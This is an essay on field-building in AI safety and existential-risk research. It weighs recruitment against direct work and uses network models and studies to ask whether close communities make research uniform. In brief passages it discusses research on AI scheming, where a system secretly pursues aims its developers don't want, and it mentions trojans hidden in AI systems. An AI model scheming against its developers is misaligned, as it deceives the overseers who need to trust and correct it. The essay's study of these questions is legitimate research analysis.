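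This result is worrying for recruiters because the newcomers were very good. A likely explanation is that universities didn't add many posts, and journals didn't add many pages, when these mathematicians arrived. In AI safety, by contrast, the full-time workforce nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025. But about twice as many people may finish fellowships in 2026 as worked in the field in 2025, so posts could still run short. Congestion is probably worse in a small field, such as research on food supply after a nuclear war, where a few grants pay for most of the jobs.

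A movement can also fall into what people in effective altruism call the meta trap, where it mostly recruits people who recruit others. Suppose ten organisers each recruit two people a year, and every recruit becomes an organiser who does the same. After three years the movement would have 270 members and look successful if judged by growth alone, but it would have produced no research. In *How valuable is movement growth?*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) says that movement-building obviously can't always be better than direct work, and sets out a model for telling when it is. The model tracks both how many people know of a movement and how favourably they see it. Both matter because clumsy publicity can make a movement better known but less liked.

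A movement that neglects direct work may also attract the wrong people. One commenter on Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) argued that interesting research attracts people who want to do research, whereas if a movement only talks about doing it, "you attract people who like to talk about research". Some direct work is therefore also community-building, and possibly the best kind. The commenter added that research teaches a movement things it couldn't have worked out in advance, and that a movement that keeps postponing the work may disband before doing it.

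### When should growth come before direct work?

Ord, a philosopher, thinks the answer depends on how far off the risk is. People understand distant problems poorly, so someone who spends a decade on one approach to AI safety may later find that another risk was greater, that the approach was a dead end, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Other things being equal, a year of research is worth more if it is done later, when people know what research they need.

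Work that increases or redirects later work is worth more if it comes early. A researcher who learns a skill at 25 can use it for longer than one who learns it at 50, and a field heading in the wrong direction wastes less effort if it changes course soon. Recruits can find more recruits, so Ord thought an hour of early movement-building might well produce a hundred hours of work later. He also warned that a movement that grows too fast may dilute its quality, change its values or collapse, and that growth slows once the most interested people have joined.

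Ord also gave one reason to start research early. Some research has to happen in sequence, just as builders have to finish one storey of a skyscraper before they start the next. If each result depends on the one before, putting 100 people on a problem in the final year can't replace 20 years of work. He was least certain about this consideration because he didn't know how many years ahead such work has to begin.

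When Ord wrote, experts in one survey gave a median date of 2040 for an even chance of roughly human-level AI, and a subgroup of leading AI researchers gave 2050. Ord thought it quite plausible that research on a specific risk was worth less than a tenth of what the same research would be worth later, and that work on growth or direction was worth ten times as much. He therefore recommended more growth, training and course-setting over the next decade, and more research on specific risks in the decades after that.

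That decade ended in 2024. If people in AI safety expect human-level AI within a few years, Ord's reasoning now gives them much less reason to put growth first. They can study existing systems, so they are less likely to be working on the wrong problem, and recruits have less time to find more recruits. His argument for growth still applies to risks that are mostly decades away.

Nobody knows which of these situations AI safety is in. Ord's later essay *Broad Timelines* argues that there isn't enough evidence to say when AI will transform the world, and that people should plan for that uncertainty, especially when dividing up work across the field. Suppose a year of direct work is worth 1 whenever powerful AI arrives, while a year of recruiting is worth 3 if it arrives late and nothing if it arrives early. Recruiting then has the higher expected value unless the chance of an early arrival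 is above two-thirds. But a whole field can do both, and probably should, because the tenth recruiter will achieve less than the first.

Sempere (2021), in *A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building*, describes a more formal treatment that he developed with the economist Philip Trammell. A movement has people and money. Its money earns a return, some of its people leave each year, and it can use both to do direct work or to recruit. The main results hold for a "patient" movement, which the model defines by a condition:

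δ < r − γη

Here r is the annual return on money and γ is the annual growth in how much a worker produces. η measures how quickly additional direct work loses value, and at η = 1 each doubling of direct work adds the same amount of good. δ is the rate at which the movement discounts the future, which includes the annual chance of losing its money, drifting from its values or suffering an existential catastrophe. If r is 5 percent, γ is 2 percent and η is 1, a movement is patient only if δ is below 3 percent. A movement that puts the annual chance of catastrophe at 4 percent isn't patient, so the main results don't apply to it.

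Under some assumptions about how hard recruiting becomes, a patient movement eventually stops growing, and a constant share of its members does direct work. Nearly all its money ends up going to either direct work (a "single-minded" state) or recruiting (a "Ponzi-esque" state). Members still do direct work in the Ponzi-esque state, which distinguishes it from the meta trap. The movement spends its money on recruiting because people are scarce and this is the cheapest way to get more of them into direct work.

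How large a movement can grow depends on how recruiting works. A simple model in the comments on *A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building* assumes that everyone recruits, money is unlimited, and the number of recruits each year equals the natural logarithm of the number of members. If 5 percent of members leave every year, the movement stops growing at about 90 people, when it gains and loses about 4.5 members a year. If the number of recruits instead depends on the square root of people multiplied by money, a movement with enough money can grow forever. Finding out which assumption is closer to the truth would require studying how real movements have grown.

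Another commenter objected that the model accounts for people leaving but not money, although rich donors can lose interest too. The reply conceded that losing donors amounts to a lower return on money, which makes a movement less likely to count as patient. A year later, effective altruism did lose a large donor when FTX collapsed. A more serious gap for existential risk, which Sempere acknowledges, is that the model treats the chance of catastrophe as fixed, although direct work in these fields is meant to lower it. The model also leaves out research that makes later work more efficient. Both omissions probably make early direct work look less valuable than it is.

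### The Center for AI Safety's estimates

One attempt to compare programmes with direct research in a single unit is the Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023). The unit is a quality-adjusted research year: a year's work at peak productivity by a research scientist of average ability, on a topic as relevant as adversarial robustness (making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them). For each participant, the model multiplies several factors and adds up the results over a career:

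research time × type of researcher × ability × relevance of topic × productivity × discount for time × chance of staying in AI

A programme's benefit is this total with the programme minus the total without it. The Center modelled three programmes at NeurIPS and compared them with paying someone to study trojans, which are harmful behaviours hidden inside an AI system.

| Option | Cost | Added research years | Research years per $1 million |
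|---|---|---|---|
| Social event | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Prize competition on trojans | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| One year of a research scientist | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Five years of a PhD student | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

The social event seems about 170 times as cost-effective as hiring the scientist, even though the Center assumed that the scientist was ten times as able as average. The event cost about $15 per participant, which implies roughly 350 people. For the estimate to hold, each would have to add about five months of good research to their career, on average, because of the event. The estimate is this high because the model counts one professor as ten scientists and spreads a very slight change of topic over many years.

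For the prize competition, the Center assumed that the average relevance of the scientists', professors' and PhD students' research rose from 5.05 to 5.15, on a scale where adversarial robustness is 1. Nobody observed this change. The Center got such figures by asking practitioners what they believed and adjusting the answers for consistency. It admits that this is not a robust method for such an important number, and recommends comparing participants' research before and after a programme with that of a control group. The Center also says that switching between two plausible views about which topics are relevant could change its estimate of a programme's impact more than a thousandfold.

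The Center offers the estimates as a starting point for discussion. It also notes that social events don't scale well, so a funder couldn't expect a million dollars spent on them to produce 29,000 research years. In a companion model of four student programmes, two were worse value than either way of paying a researcher directly. These numbers are now mainly of historical interest, but they illustrate why a cost-effectiveness figure for community-building means little without evidence on whether community-building changes what people work on.

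The result also depends on the discount rate. The Center treats research a year from now as worth 20 percent less than research today, because early work can shape a young field. Ord's 2014 argument supports the opposite view, because he expected later research to be better aimed. Suppose the programme in the worked example takes resources from direct work in the first year, and its recruits do their additional work in the second and third. At the Center's discount rate, the gain of 3 researcher-years is then worth only 2.16, so even the version that takes 2.5 researcher-years from direct work is a net loss.

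### If AI does more of the research

A commenter on Bergal's essay questioned how long recruits stay useful, expecting that half of the field's newcomers would never catch up with AI systems. If AI overtakes new researchers in three years and training takes one, each recruit has two useful years. In the worked example, the gain would then be 3 researcher-years, even if the six people would never have entered the field otherwise. Each recruit would contribute far less than the 30-year career assumed in the multiplier argument, but mentors would spend as much time on training as before.

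One reply was that able newcomers will use AI systems to fill gaps in their skills, so they can contribute without five years of experience. The first commenter agreed about the five years but thought that a newcomer with little knowledge of AI safety would end up managing a group of AI agents, and that another AI agent could soon do that job. If this is right, fellows will also have less to offer their mentors, who could give the same experiments to an AI system. The programme would then lose the free research that helped to make up for the time spent on mentoring.

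Bergal says recruits often do useful work within a year, and another commenter says the same of some high school students. That makes up for the time spent mentoring them only if their work stays useful for long enough, and neither commenter gave figures. If AI does overtake newcomers soon, programmes for experienced professionals, who need less training, look better by comparison. Bergal separately lists programmes for mid-career professionals among the projects worth starting now.

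### Recruits who make AI more powerful

Direct work could lose even more if community-building sends people into work that increases the risk. The largest version of this worry is that it helped to found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Suppose those companies brought powerful AI forward by one year. A field of 1,100 people would then lose 1,100 researcher-years of preparation, as much as about 370 programmes like the one in the example would gain before costs. Bergal's reply applies to this estimate too, because without community-building far fewer than 1,100 people would have been there to use the extra year.

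Bergal doubts that the world would have gained much time without the companies, and expects future programmes to speed up AI much less, if at all, because so much money and talent now goes into AI for other reasons. Bergal accepts that community-building can also do harm by misrepresenting ideas to the public, alienating possible allies or giving power to people who misuse it, and cites Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded FTX, as an example of substantial harm.

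In the 2024 survey of MATS alumni, 49 percent of respondents, or about 35 people, had jobs or internships in alignment or control (keeping AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned), while one worked on capabilities. The commenter from MATS reported a lower ratio of safety to capabilities researchers, 8 to 1, using data that follow alumni over time. The lower ratio seems more believable because alumni who had left safety were probably less likely to answer the survey. At that ratio, MATS does net harm only if one capabilities researcher does more harm than eight safety researchers do good.

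Another commenter thought some community-building is predictably very good for the world and some predictably very bad. The commenter's rough test was whether a programme puts people in positions that reward building more powerful AI or gaining power themselves, or in positions that mainly reward helping others understand what is happening. A programme could begin to apply this test by recording each former participant's employer, team and duties, and checking again after five years, since someone who joins a company's safety team may later move to another part of the company.

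## Does a close community make research uniform?

A field can recruit many capable people and still waste much of their effort if they all pursue the same few ideas. Nobody knows in advance which approach to an existential risk will work, so a field benefits from research diversity, meaning effort spread over different questions, methods and assumptions. Close contact spreads good ideas and mistakes equally quickly, and people who notice a mistake may be reluctant to embarrass their friends.

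### How researchers come to think alike

Newcomers who take the same courses and read the same forums start with much the same list of important problems. Mentors then pass on their own agendas. MATS mentors pick fellows to suit their projects, so a mentor with four places adds four researchers to their agenda, whether or not those researchers would have chosen it themselves. In a 2024 paper quoted by Transformer, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked about why so many people work on mechanistic interpretability: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

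A dominant funder can make a field more uniform without changing anyone's mind. If it funds one kind of proposal and rejects another, the people whose proposals it rejects find other work, and those who remain agree with the funder more than the original group did.

Criticism is also harder among friends. Transformer reports that nearly every AI safety researcher in the Bay Area has close friends, colleagues or partners in the same office or at a leading AI company. Someone who finds a serious flaw in a friend's paper may mention it privately and never publish it, so everyone else keeps relying on the paper. Employers can discourage criticism too. A former OpenAI employee said that policy, communications and legal staff scrutinized papers before publication, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. A former researcher there said that claims about how good AI will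 be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its dangers. That pressure counteracts any shared tendency to exaggerate the dangers, but the two biases won't necessarily cancel out, because they may affect different papers.

Deference can make a group uniform even when everyone in it is honest and sensible. Zollman (2025) explains this in *Beliefs and Social Networks* with a bag of red and blue marbles. Each person privately draws three, then announces which colour they think is more common in the bag. Suppose the first person draws two red and one blue, and says "red". The second draws one red and two blue. She knows that the first person saw at least two reds, so their six marbles are either evenly split or mostly red, and she also says "red". The third and fourth also draw one red and two blue, reason similarly, and say "red". Seven of the twelve marbles drawn were blue, but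 nobody has said "blue". Groups in laboratory experiments do waste information like this, though people who stubbornly trust their own marbles help everyone who speaks after them. The same could happen in a research field, where senior people often speak first.

Shared errors make agreement among researchers weaker evidence than it looks. If any two researchers' errors of judgement have a correlation of 0.1, averaging 100 opinions is only about as accurate as averaging nine independent ones (100 ÷ [1 + 99 × 0.1]). Recruiting another 900 people with the same reading and mentors would raise the equivalent number of independent opinions to just under ten.

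### How sharing results can mislead a group

The best-known argument that researchers can share too much comes from an earlier paper by the same philosopher, Kevin Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). It uses a model that two economists, Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal, had developed:

1. Researchers can use an old method, whose success rate they know, or a new one that is either slightly better or slightly worse.
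2. Each starts with a random belief about the new method and uses whichever method seems better.
3. Each sees their own results and those of the people they are connected to, and adjusts their belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence.
4. They repeat this until everyone has given up the new method, or everyone is more than 99.99 percent sure that it is better.

Researchers who use the old method learn nothing about the new one, so once everyone has given up the new method, the group can never discover that this was a mistake.

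In Zollman's example, four medical researchers put the chance that a new treatment is better at 33, 49, 51 and 66 percent. Only the last two, C and D, try it. The treatment really is better, which gives each experiment a 60 percent chance of a favourable result. (If it were worse, the chance would be 40 percent.) But both experiments go badly, as they will 16 percent of the time. Bayes' rule says:

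new odds = old odds × (chance of this result if the treatment is better ÷ chance if it is worse)

D starts with odds of 66 to 34, or 1.94. Each bad result multiplies the odds by 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or two-thirds, so two of them bring the odds to 0.86, a probability of 46 percent. D gives up, and so does everyone else. If D had known only her own result, her probability would have been about 56 percent and she would have tried again.

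If 60 percent of results in this example are favourable, the chance that bad results will ever outnumber good ones by k is (2/3)ᵏ. If all four researchers share everything, they abandon the treatment for good once bad results outnumber good ones by two, which has a 44 percent chance. Now suppose that C and D don't hear from each other, and tell the other two only when they are nearly certain. C, who was barely in favour, gives up once bad results are ahead by one, a 67 percent chance. D gives up once they are ahead by two, a 44 percent chance. The group loses the treatment only if both give up, which has a 30 percent chance. This arrangement is slower, because at most two people are gathering evidence, whereas all four might soon have been doing so if the group shared everything.

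Zollman simulated groups of researchers connected in different ways, running each simulation 10,000 times. Researchers in a circle, each hearing only from the two people beside them, settled on the better method more often than researchers who all heard from one another. With ten researchers, the circle succeeded in about 97 percent of runs, compared with 89 percent when everyone shared, but it took much longer. Among all possible networks of six people, the most reliable had few connections and the fastest had nearly all of them.

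The well-connected groups went wrong because everyone saw the same run of unlucky results at once. After disappointing results, about four times as many people changed method in a fully connected group of six as in the most reliable group of that size. When the new method was worse, every group eventually got the right answer, and more contact only made this happen sooner. Limiting contact therefore makes groups less likely to abandon good new ideas, but also slower to abandon bad ones.

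### When the advantage disappears

Zollman made the two methods very hard to tell apart, since the old one worked 50 percent of the time and the new one 50.1 percent. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the model with easier problems and larger groups. With ten researchers who each tried their method 1,000 times a round, the circle's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new method worked 51 percent of the time, and disappeared when it worked 52.5 percent of the time.

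Large groups hardly benefited from having fewer connections, even when the problem was as hard as Zollman's. With 100 researchers, the fully connected group found the truth in 99.12 percent of runs and took 20 rounds on average. The circle found it in every run but took 1,977 rounds. Few people would wait about a hundred times as long to avoid an error that occurs in less than 1 percent of runs.

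Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that sparse contact helps only when researchers are few, data are scarce and the methods are nearly equal. Parts of existential-risk research seem to fit these conditions. Ten people who work on the same question about engineered pandemics may get one weak piece of evidence a year, and two approaches to AI alignment can stay hard to compare for a long time. But the model alone can't establish that sparse contact would help in these fields. Rosenstock and colleagues warn that nobody knows which real communities it describes, and its researchers, unlike real ones, never test a method they think is worse. This matters because the better-connected groups did best in a related model where people sometimes test such methods out of curiosity. Connection also helped in a model where some members were trying to win everyone else over to their own view, which could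 matter in a field where companies have products to defend.

### What happened with real people

Laboratory experiments have also produced conflicting results. Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative learning in networks*, ran 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 people searched for good solutions to a complex problem and could see some of one another's results. They chose a kind of problem on which earlier theory predicted that poorly connected groups would do better, but the better-connected groups outperformed them.

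Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, found the opposite. They recruited 180 people trained in statistics for eight contests, each between two groups working on the same problem. In one contest, people had to choose which of 14 variables to use to predict a company's weekly sales, from 16,384 possible combinations. In each contest, members of one group saw the four best solutions anyone in their group had found, while members of the other saw only the solutions of four neighbours. In each of 15 rounds, people could adjust their own solution or copy someone else's.

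After the first round, the average solution was 69 percent better in the connected groups than in the sparse groups, because everyone in the connected groups had copied the early leaders. By the end, the sparse groups had won all eight contests. They found the best possible solution in four of them, while the connected groups never found it. People in both kinds of group experimented equally often, but those in the sparse groups tried different kinds of solution, while those in the connected groups made small changes to the same few.

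The design may have contributed to this. The connected groups saw only the leaders' solutions, which encouraged copying. The software also returned anyone who tried a worse solution to their previous one, so nobody could use a worse solution as a step towards a better one. Brackbill and Centola did this deliberately, to imitate workplaces that demand constant improvement. Researchers who need results for next year's grant application may be in a similar position, unlike those with five years of secure funding.

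How people use their contacts may explain much of the disagreement. *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016) simulated groups solving complex problems. Sparse networks did better when people copied the best performer they could see, and connected ones did better when people followed the majority. *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) modeled both copying a colleague's solution and collaborating, which meant combining different skills to find a new one. Groups that mainly collaborated did best with many connections, while groups that only copied did best with few and often did worse than people working alone.

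If that is right, two community activities of the same size could have opposite effects on diversity. A forum where newcomers adopt the highest-rated research agenda encourages copying. A workshop where an engineer and an epidemiologist solve a problem that neither could solve alone encourages collaboration, so more contact there should increase diversity.

Even without pressure from funders or friends, groups tend to settle on one answer. *Propagation of innovations in networked groups* (Mason, Jones and Goldstone, 2008) found that group members converged on similar solutions even when an equally good alternative existed. Zollman's 2025 review concludes that a diversity of approaches helps with hard problems and usually slows a group down. That seems a fair summary of the models, but the experiments support it less than the review implies. The review cites Mason and Watts as an experiment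 in which limiting information can help, although they reported that the connected groups did better.

### When a leading scientist dies

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) provides some of the best evidence from outside the laboratory that a dominant group can keep other ideas out. The study covers 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, and who had published an average of 138 papers each. It compares the small subfields they had worked in with similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive.

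After a star scientist died, their collaborators published less in the subfield, as the earlier work on co-authors would suggest. Other scientists published more, and Azoulay and colleagues put the increase at 8.6 percent in a working-paper version. The newcomers mostly came from other fields and were not the star's old rivals. They drew on different earlier research, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

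Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had used their influence over grants or journals to keep people out. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a famous scientist. After a star died, the surviving collaborators could still make entry harder. Fewer outsiders came in where those collaborators formed a tight network or could limit access to funding or publication.

Many existential-risk researchers work in tight networks like these, with few funders, so the study gives some reason to worry that capable outsiders are avoiding subjects that a few well-known people dominate. But it covers small subfields of a huge discipline, where a biologist who feels unwelcome in one can easily move to another, and where many trained people are ready to enter when a star dies. Azoulay and colleagues advise against applying the results to fields with a different structure. A young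 field may also need its leading people more, because nobody can replace them.

### The charge against existential-risk fields

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) argues that one set of moral views has dominated the study of existential risk since Bostrom's early papers. It calls this set the techno-utopian approach, which has three parts. Transhumanism holds that it would be valuable for people to develop into something beyond present-day humans. Total utilitarianism aims at the greatest sum of well-being, including that of people who would not otherwise exist. Strong longtermism holds that, at least in some situations, we ought to choose whatever has the best expected effect on the far future.

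Cremer and Kemp think the field's definitions reflect these views. They argue that under Bostrom's original definition, a society that lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war. A researcher who accepts that definition may see a long pause in technology as a danger, while someone else would see it as a sensible precaution.

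Their main evidence is that the field's most cited papers and best-known books share much of this outlook, and that few people cite the alternatives. They also cite a survey in which only 23.6 percent of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the broad family of theories that includes total utilitarianism. They accept that an unrepresentative view may still be correct, but they object to relying on one such view when the decisions affect everybody.

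This makes a good case that the founding texts express unusual values. It doesn't show that close contact made researchers agree, because people who already held those values had the most reason to join. Asking newcomers about their moral views when they arrive and again two years later could separate the two explanations.

*Doing EA Better* (2023), an essay by an anonymous group on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the movement too homogeneous, hierarchical and insular, and said that its culture discouraged deep criticism. The philosopher Adrian Currie argued in *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science* (2019) that research on existential risk needs creativity, and that the ordinary incentives of science discourage it. If he is right, moving this research into universities could replace one kind of conformity with another.

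*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, criticizes the methods used to study AI scheming, in which a system secretly pursues aims its developers don't want. It compares this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, when researchers who hoped to find language read too much into a few striking examples. In a passage that Transformer quotes, Summerfield and colleagues say that a small set of overlapping authors wrote most of the papers claiming that AI systems scheme. They argue that groupthink was a constant risk because these authors belonged to a close community that already expected very powerful AI soon. They took scheming seriously and wanted more rigorous studies of it. Their criticism applies to the studies available in 2025 and doesn't show whether later systems scheme.

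Transformer also describes a dispute over mechanistic interpretability. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them. Researchers who study language processing complained that newcomers to interpretability ignored their field's conferences and so reinvented existing methods. David Krueger once listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in the usual places, including that "all the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

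Reinventing a method clearly wastes time, because a library search could have saved somebody months of work. It is harder to judge whether the field put too many people into interpretability, and Hendrycks leads an organisation with its own research priorities. Google DeepMind had said it was pulling back from some of this work by the time the article appeared, so at least one large group could change direction. But one employer's decision can also move many people at once.

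Transformer published this criticism even though it depends on Coefficient Giving, so relying on a funder doesn't always stop people from criticising it. But criticising a funder is probably easier for a news outlet than for a researcher whose one-year grant is about to end.

### In defence of a close community

The usual defence of skipping outside review is that it takes too long. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he likened to three years in any other field. If a safety test becomes obsolete when the next model appears, a review that arrives after that has little value. This is a good reason to publish before review, but a weaker reason to skip outside review altogether, because people can keep building on a mistake long after the model it concerned has gone out of use.

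Trust is also useful. People show unfinished work and admit failures more readily to those they know. In biosecurity, some findings could help an attacker, so researchers may be right to discuss them only with people they have vetted. But then nobody outside that small group can catch its mistakes.

A community may also agree because its members have seen the same good evidence, which is why astronomers all believe the Earth goes round the Sun. Most academics dismissed research on AI alignment until quite recently, but Saphra now calls AI safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. By Zollman's reasoning, the early alignment community was a group poorly connected to the rest of computer science that kept working on a neglected idea until others took it up. Its isolation may have made the larger field more diverse, even if the community itself was uniform.

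Finally, diversity makes success less likely if the alternatives are bad. Suppose 100 researchers can work on a popular agenda, which has a 60 percent chance of being sound, or on a rival one, and at most one of the two can succeed. If an agenda is sound, each person working on it has a 2 percent chance of making it work. A sound agenda has an 87 percent chance of success with 100 people, 80 percent with 80 and 33 percent with 20.

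| Chance that the rival agenda is sound | Success if all 100 work on the popular agenda | Success if 20 switch to the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 52% | 58% |
| 12% | 52% | 52% |
| 5% | 52% | 50% |

Moving 20 people helps if the rival idea has more than about a 12 percent chance of being sound. An idea that will probably fail can therefore be worth supporting, though not every sincerely held idea is. But the members of a close community estimate that chance themselves, and if they all learned the subject from the same people, they may all put it too low.

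### How concentrated is the work?

Few published statistics show how varied existential-risk research is. In the winter of 2023–24, 52 percent of MATS fellows' end-of-programme presentations featured interpretability. MATS thought this share was too large and planned to reduce it. It also recognised that, with about 60 fellows in a field it estimated at 500 technical researchers, it could accidentally change the composition of the whole field.

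A diversity index turns such shares into a number that people can compare from year to year:

effective number of topics = 1 ÷ (sum of the squared shares)

Seven equally popular topics give an index of 7. If one topic takes 52 percent and six others take 8 percent each, the index is about 3.2, so the cohort is about as varied as one split evenly among three topics. A single cohort can't show whether AI safety research was becoming narrower. The index also depends on how topics are labeled. Interpretability includes rival methods whose supporters disagree sharply, while projects with different labels may share one doubtful assumption about how AI will develop. A better method would be to give outsiders a sample of papers and ask them to record the assumptions behind each one.

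The same formula works for funders. If one pays for 60 percent of a field and four others pay for 10 percent each, the field has an effective 2.5 funders, not five. Doing this calculation for AI safety would require knowing what every funder gave. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving had put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. The funder's own later totals were higher, though they may cover different kinds of grant, and none of these figures includes other donors. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution may come to as much as 16 percent of what it expected to commit in 2026, so the variety of research now depends considerably on how many different approaches Resolution tries.

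Researchers could test Summerfield and colleagues' claim about overlapping authors by collecting every paper on scheming and finding the smallest group of people who between them wrote or co-wrote half of the papers. If ten people account for half the papers on scheming, and it takes 40 in a comparable area of computer science, the claim is probably right. A small group of authors can still be correct, but it would then be more important for somebody outside the group to repeat the main experiments.

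### Ways to keep rival ideas alive

Rosenstock and colleagues point out that a field can protect a promising idea without cutting contact between researchers. Some researchers can keep testing a method that looks worse, or the field can demand more evidence before dropping it. In the example of the four medical researchers, if all four share every result but D keeps testing the treatment until bad results outnumber good ones by four instead of two, the chance that the group abandons the better treatment falls from 44 percent to 20 percent. It was 30 percent when C and D worked apart. The drawback is that if the treatment were actually worse, D would keep giving it to patients for longer.

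A funder could imitate this by promising an unpopular agenda three years of support and agreeing at the start on what result would end it. Without that agreement, a weak idea could survive for as long as its supporters refused to give it up. A funder choosing the rivals itself might pick people who disagree with it only about details, so it could give a fixed sum to a panel of critics and let them choose. MATS already considers whether a mentor's agenda is worth exploring in case the main approaches fail, but it also asks trusted experts what they think of the mentor, which may favour agendas the experts already like.

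Outside reviewers cost less, though they need payment because academics already have more reviewing than they can do well. A specialist in language processing could tell an interpretability team within a day that its method already exists. In studies of scheming, people who don't know what the experimenters hope to find could score the transcripts, along with transcripts from a version of the test in which the system has no reason to scheme. Outsiders may reject good work because its premises seem strange, so it would help to have them judge the methods separately.

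Cremer and Kemp also want public deliberation in which non-experts help decide which risks are worth taking. This could correct a narrow set of values, such as the view that a world without technological progress is a catastrophe. It would help much less with technical mistakes, because a citizens' panel can't tell whether an experiment on a neural network had the right control.

Separate hubs are the remedy closest to Zollman's model. Groups in different cities could work on a problem independently for a year and then compare results, which would give each group time to develop an idea before hearing why others think it will fail. This suits slow problems better than urgent ones. If very powerful AI is two years away, a year of working apart would take half the remaining time, but researchers who study food supplies after a nuclear war may have time for this. A new office in another country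 also adds little diversity if its members read the same forum and send their proposals to the same funder as the other groups.
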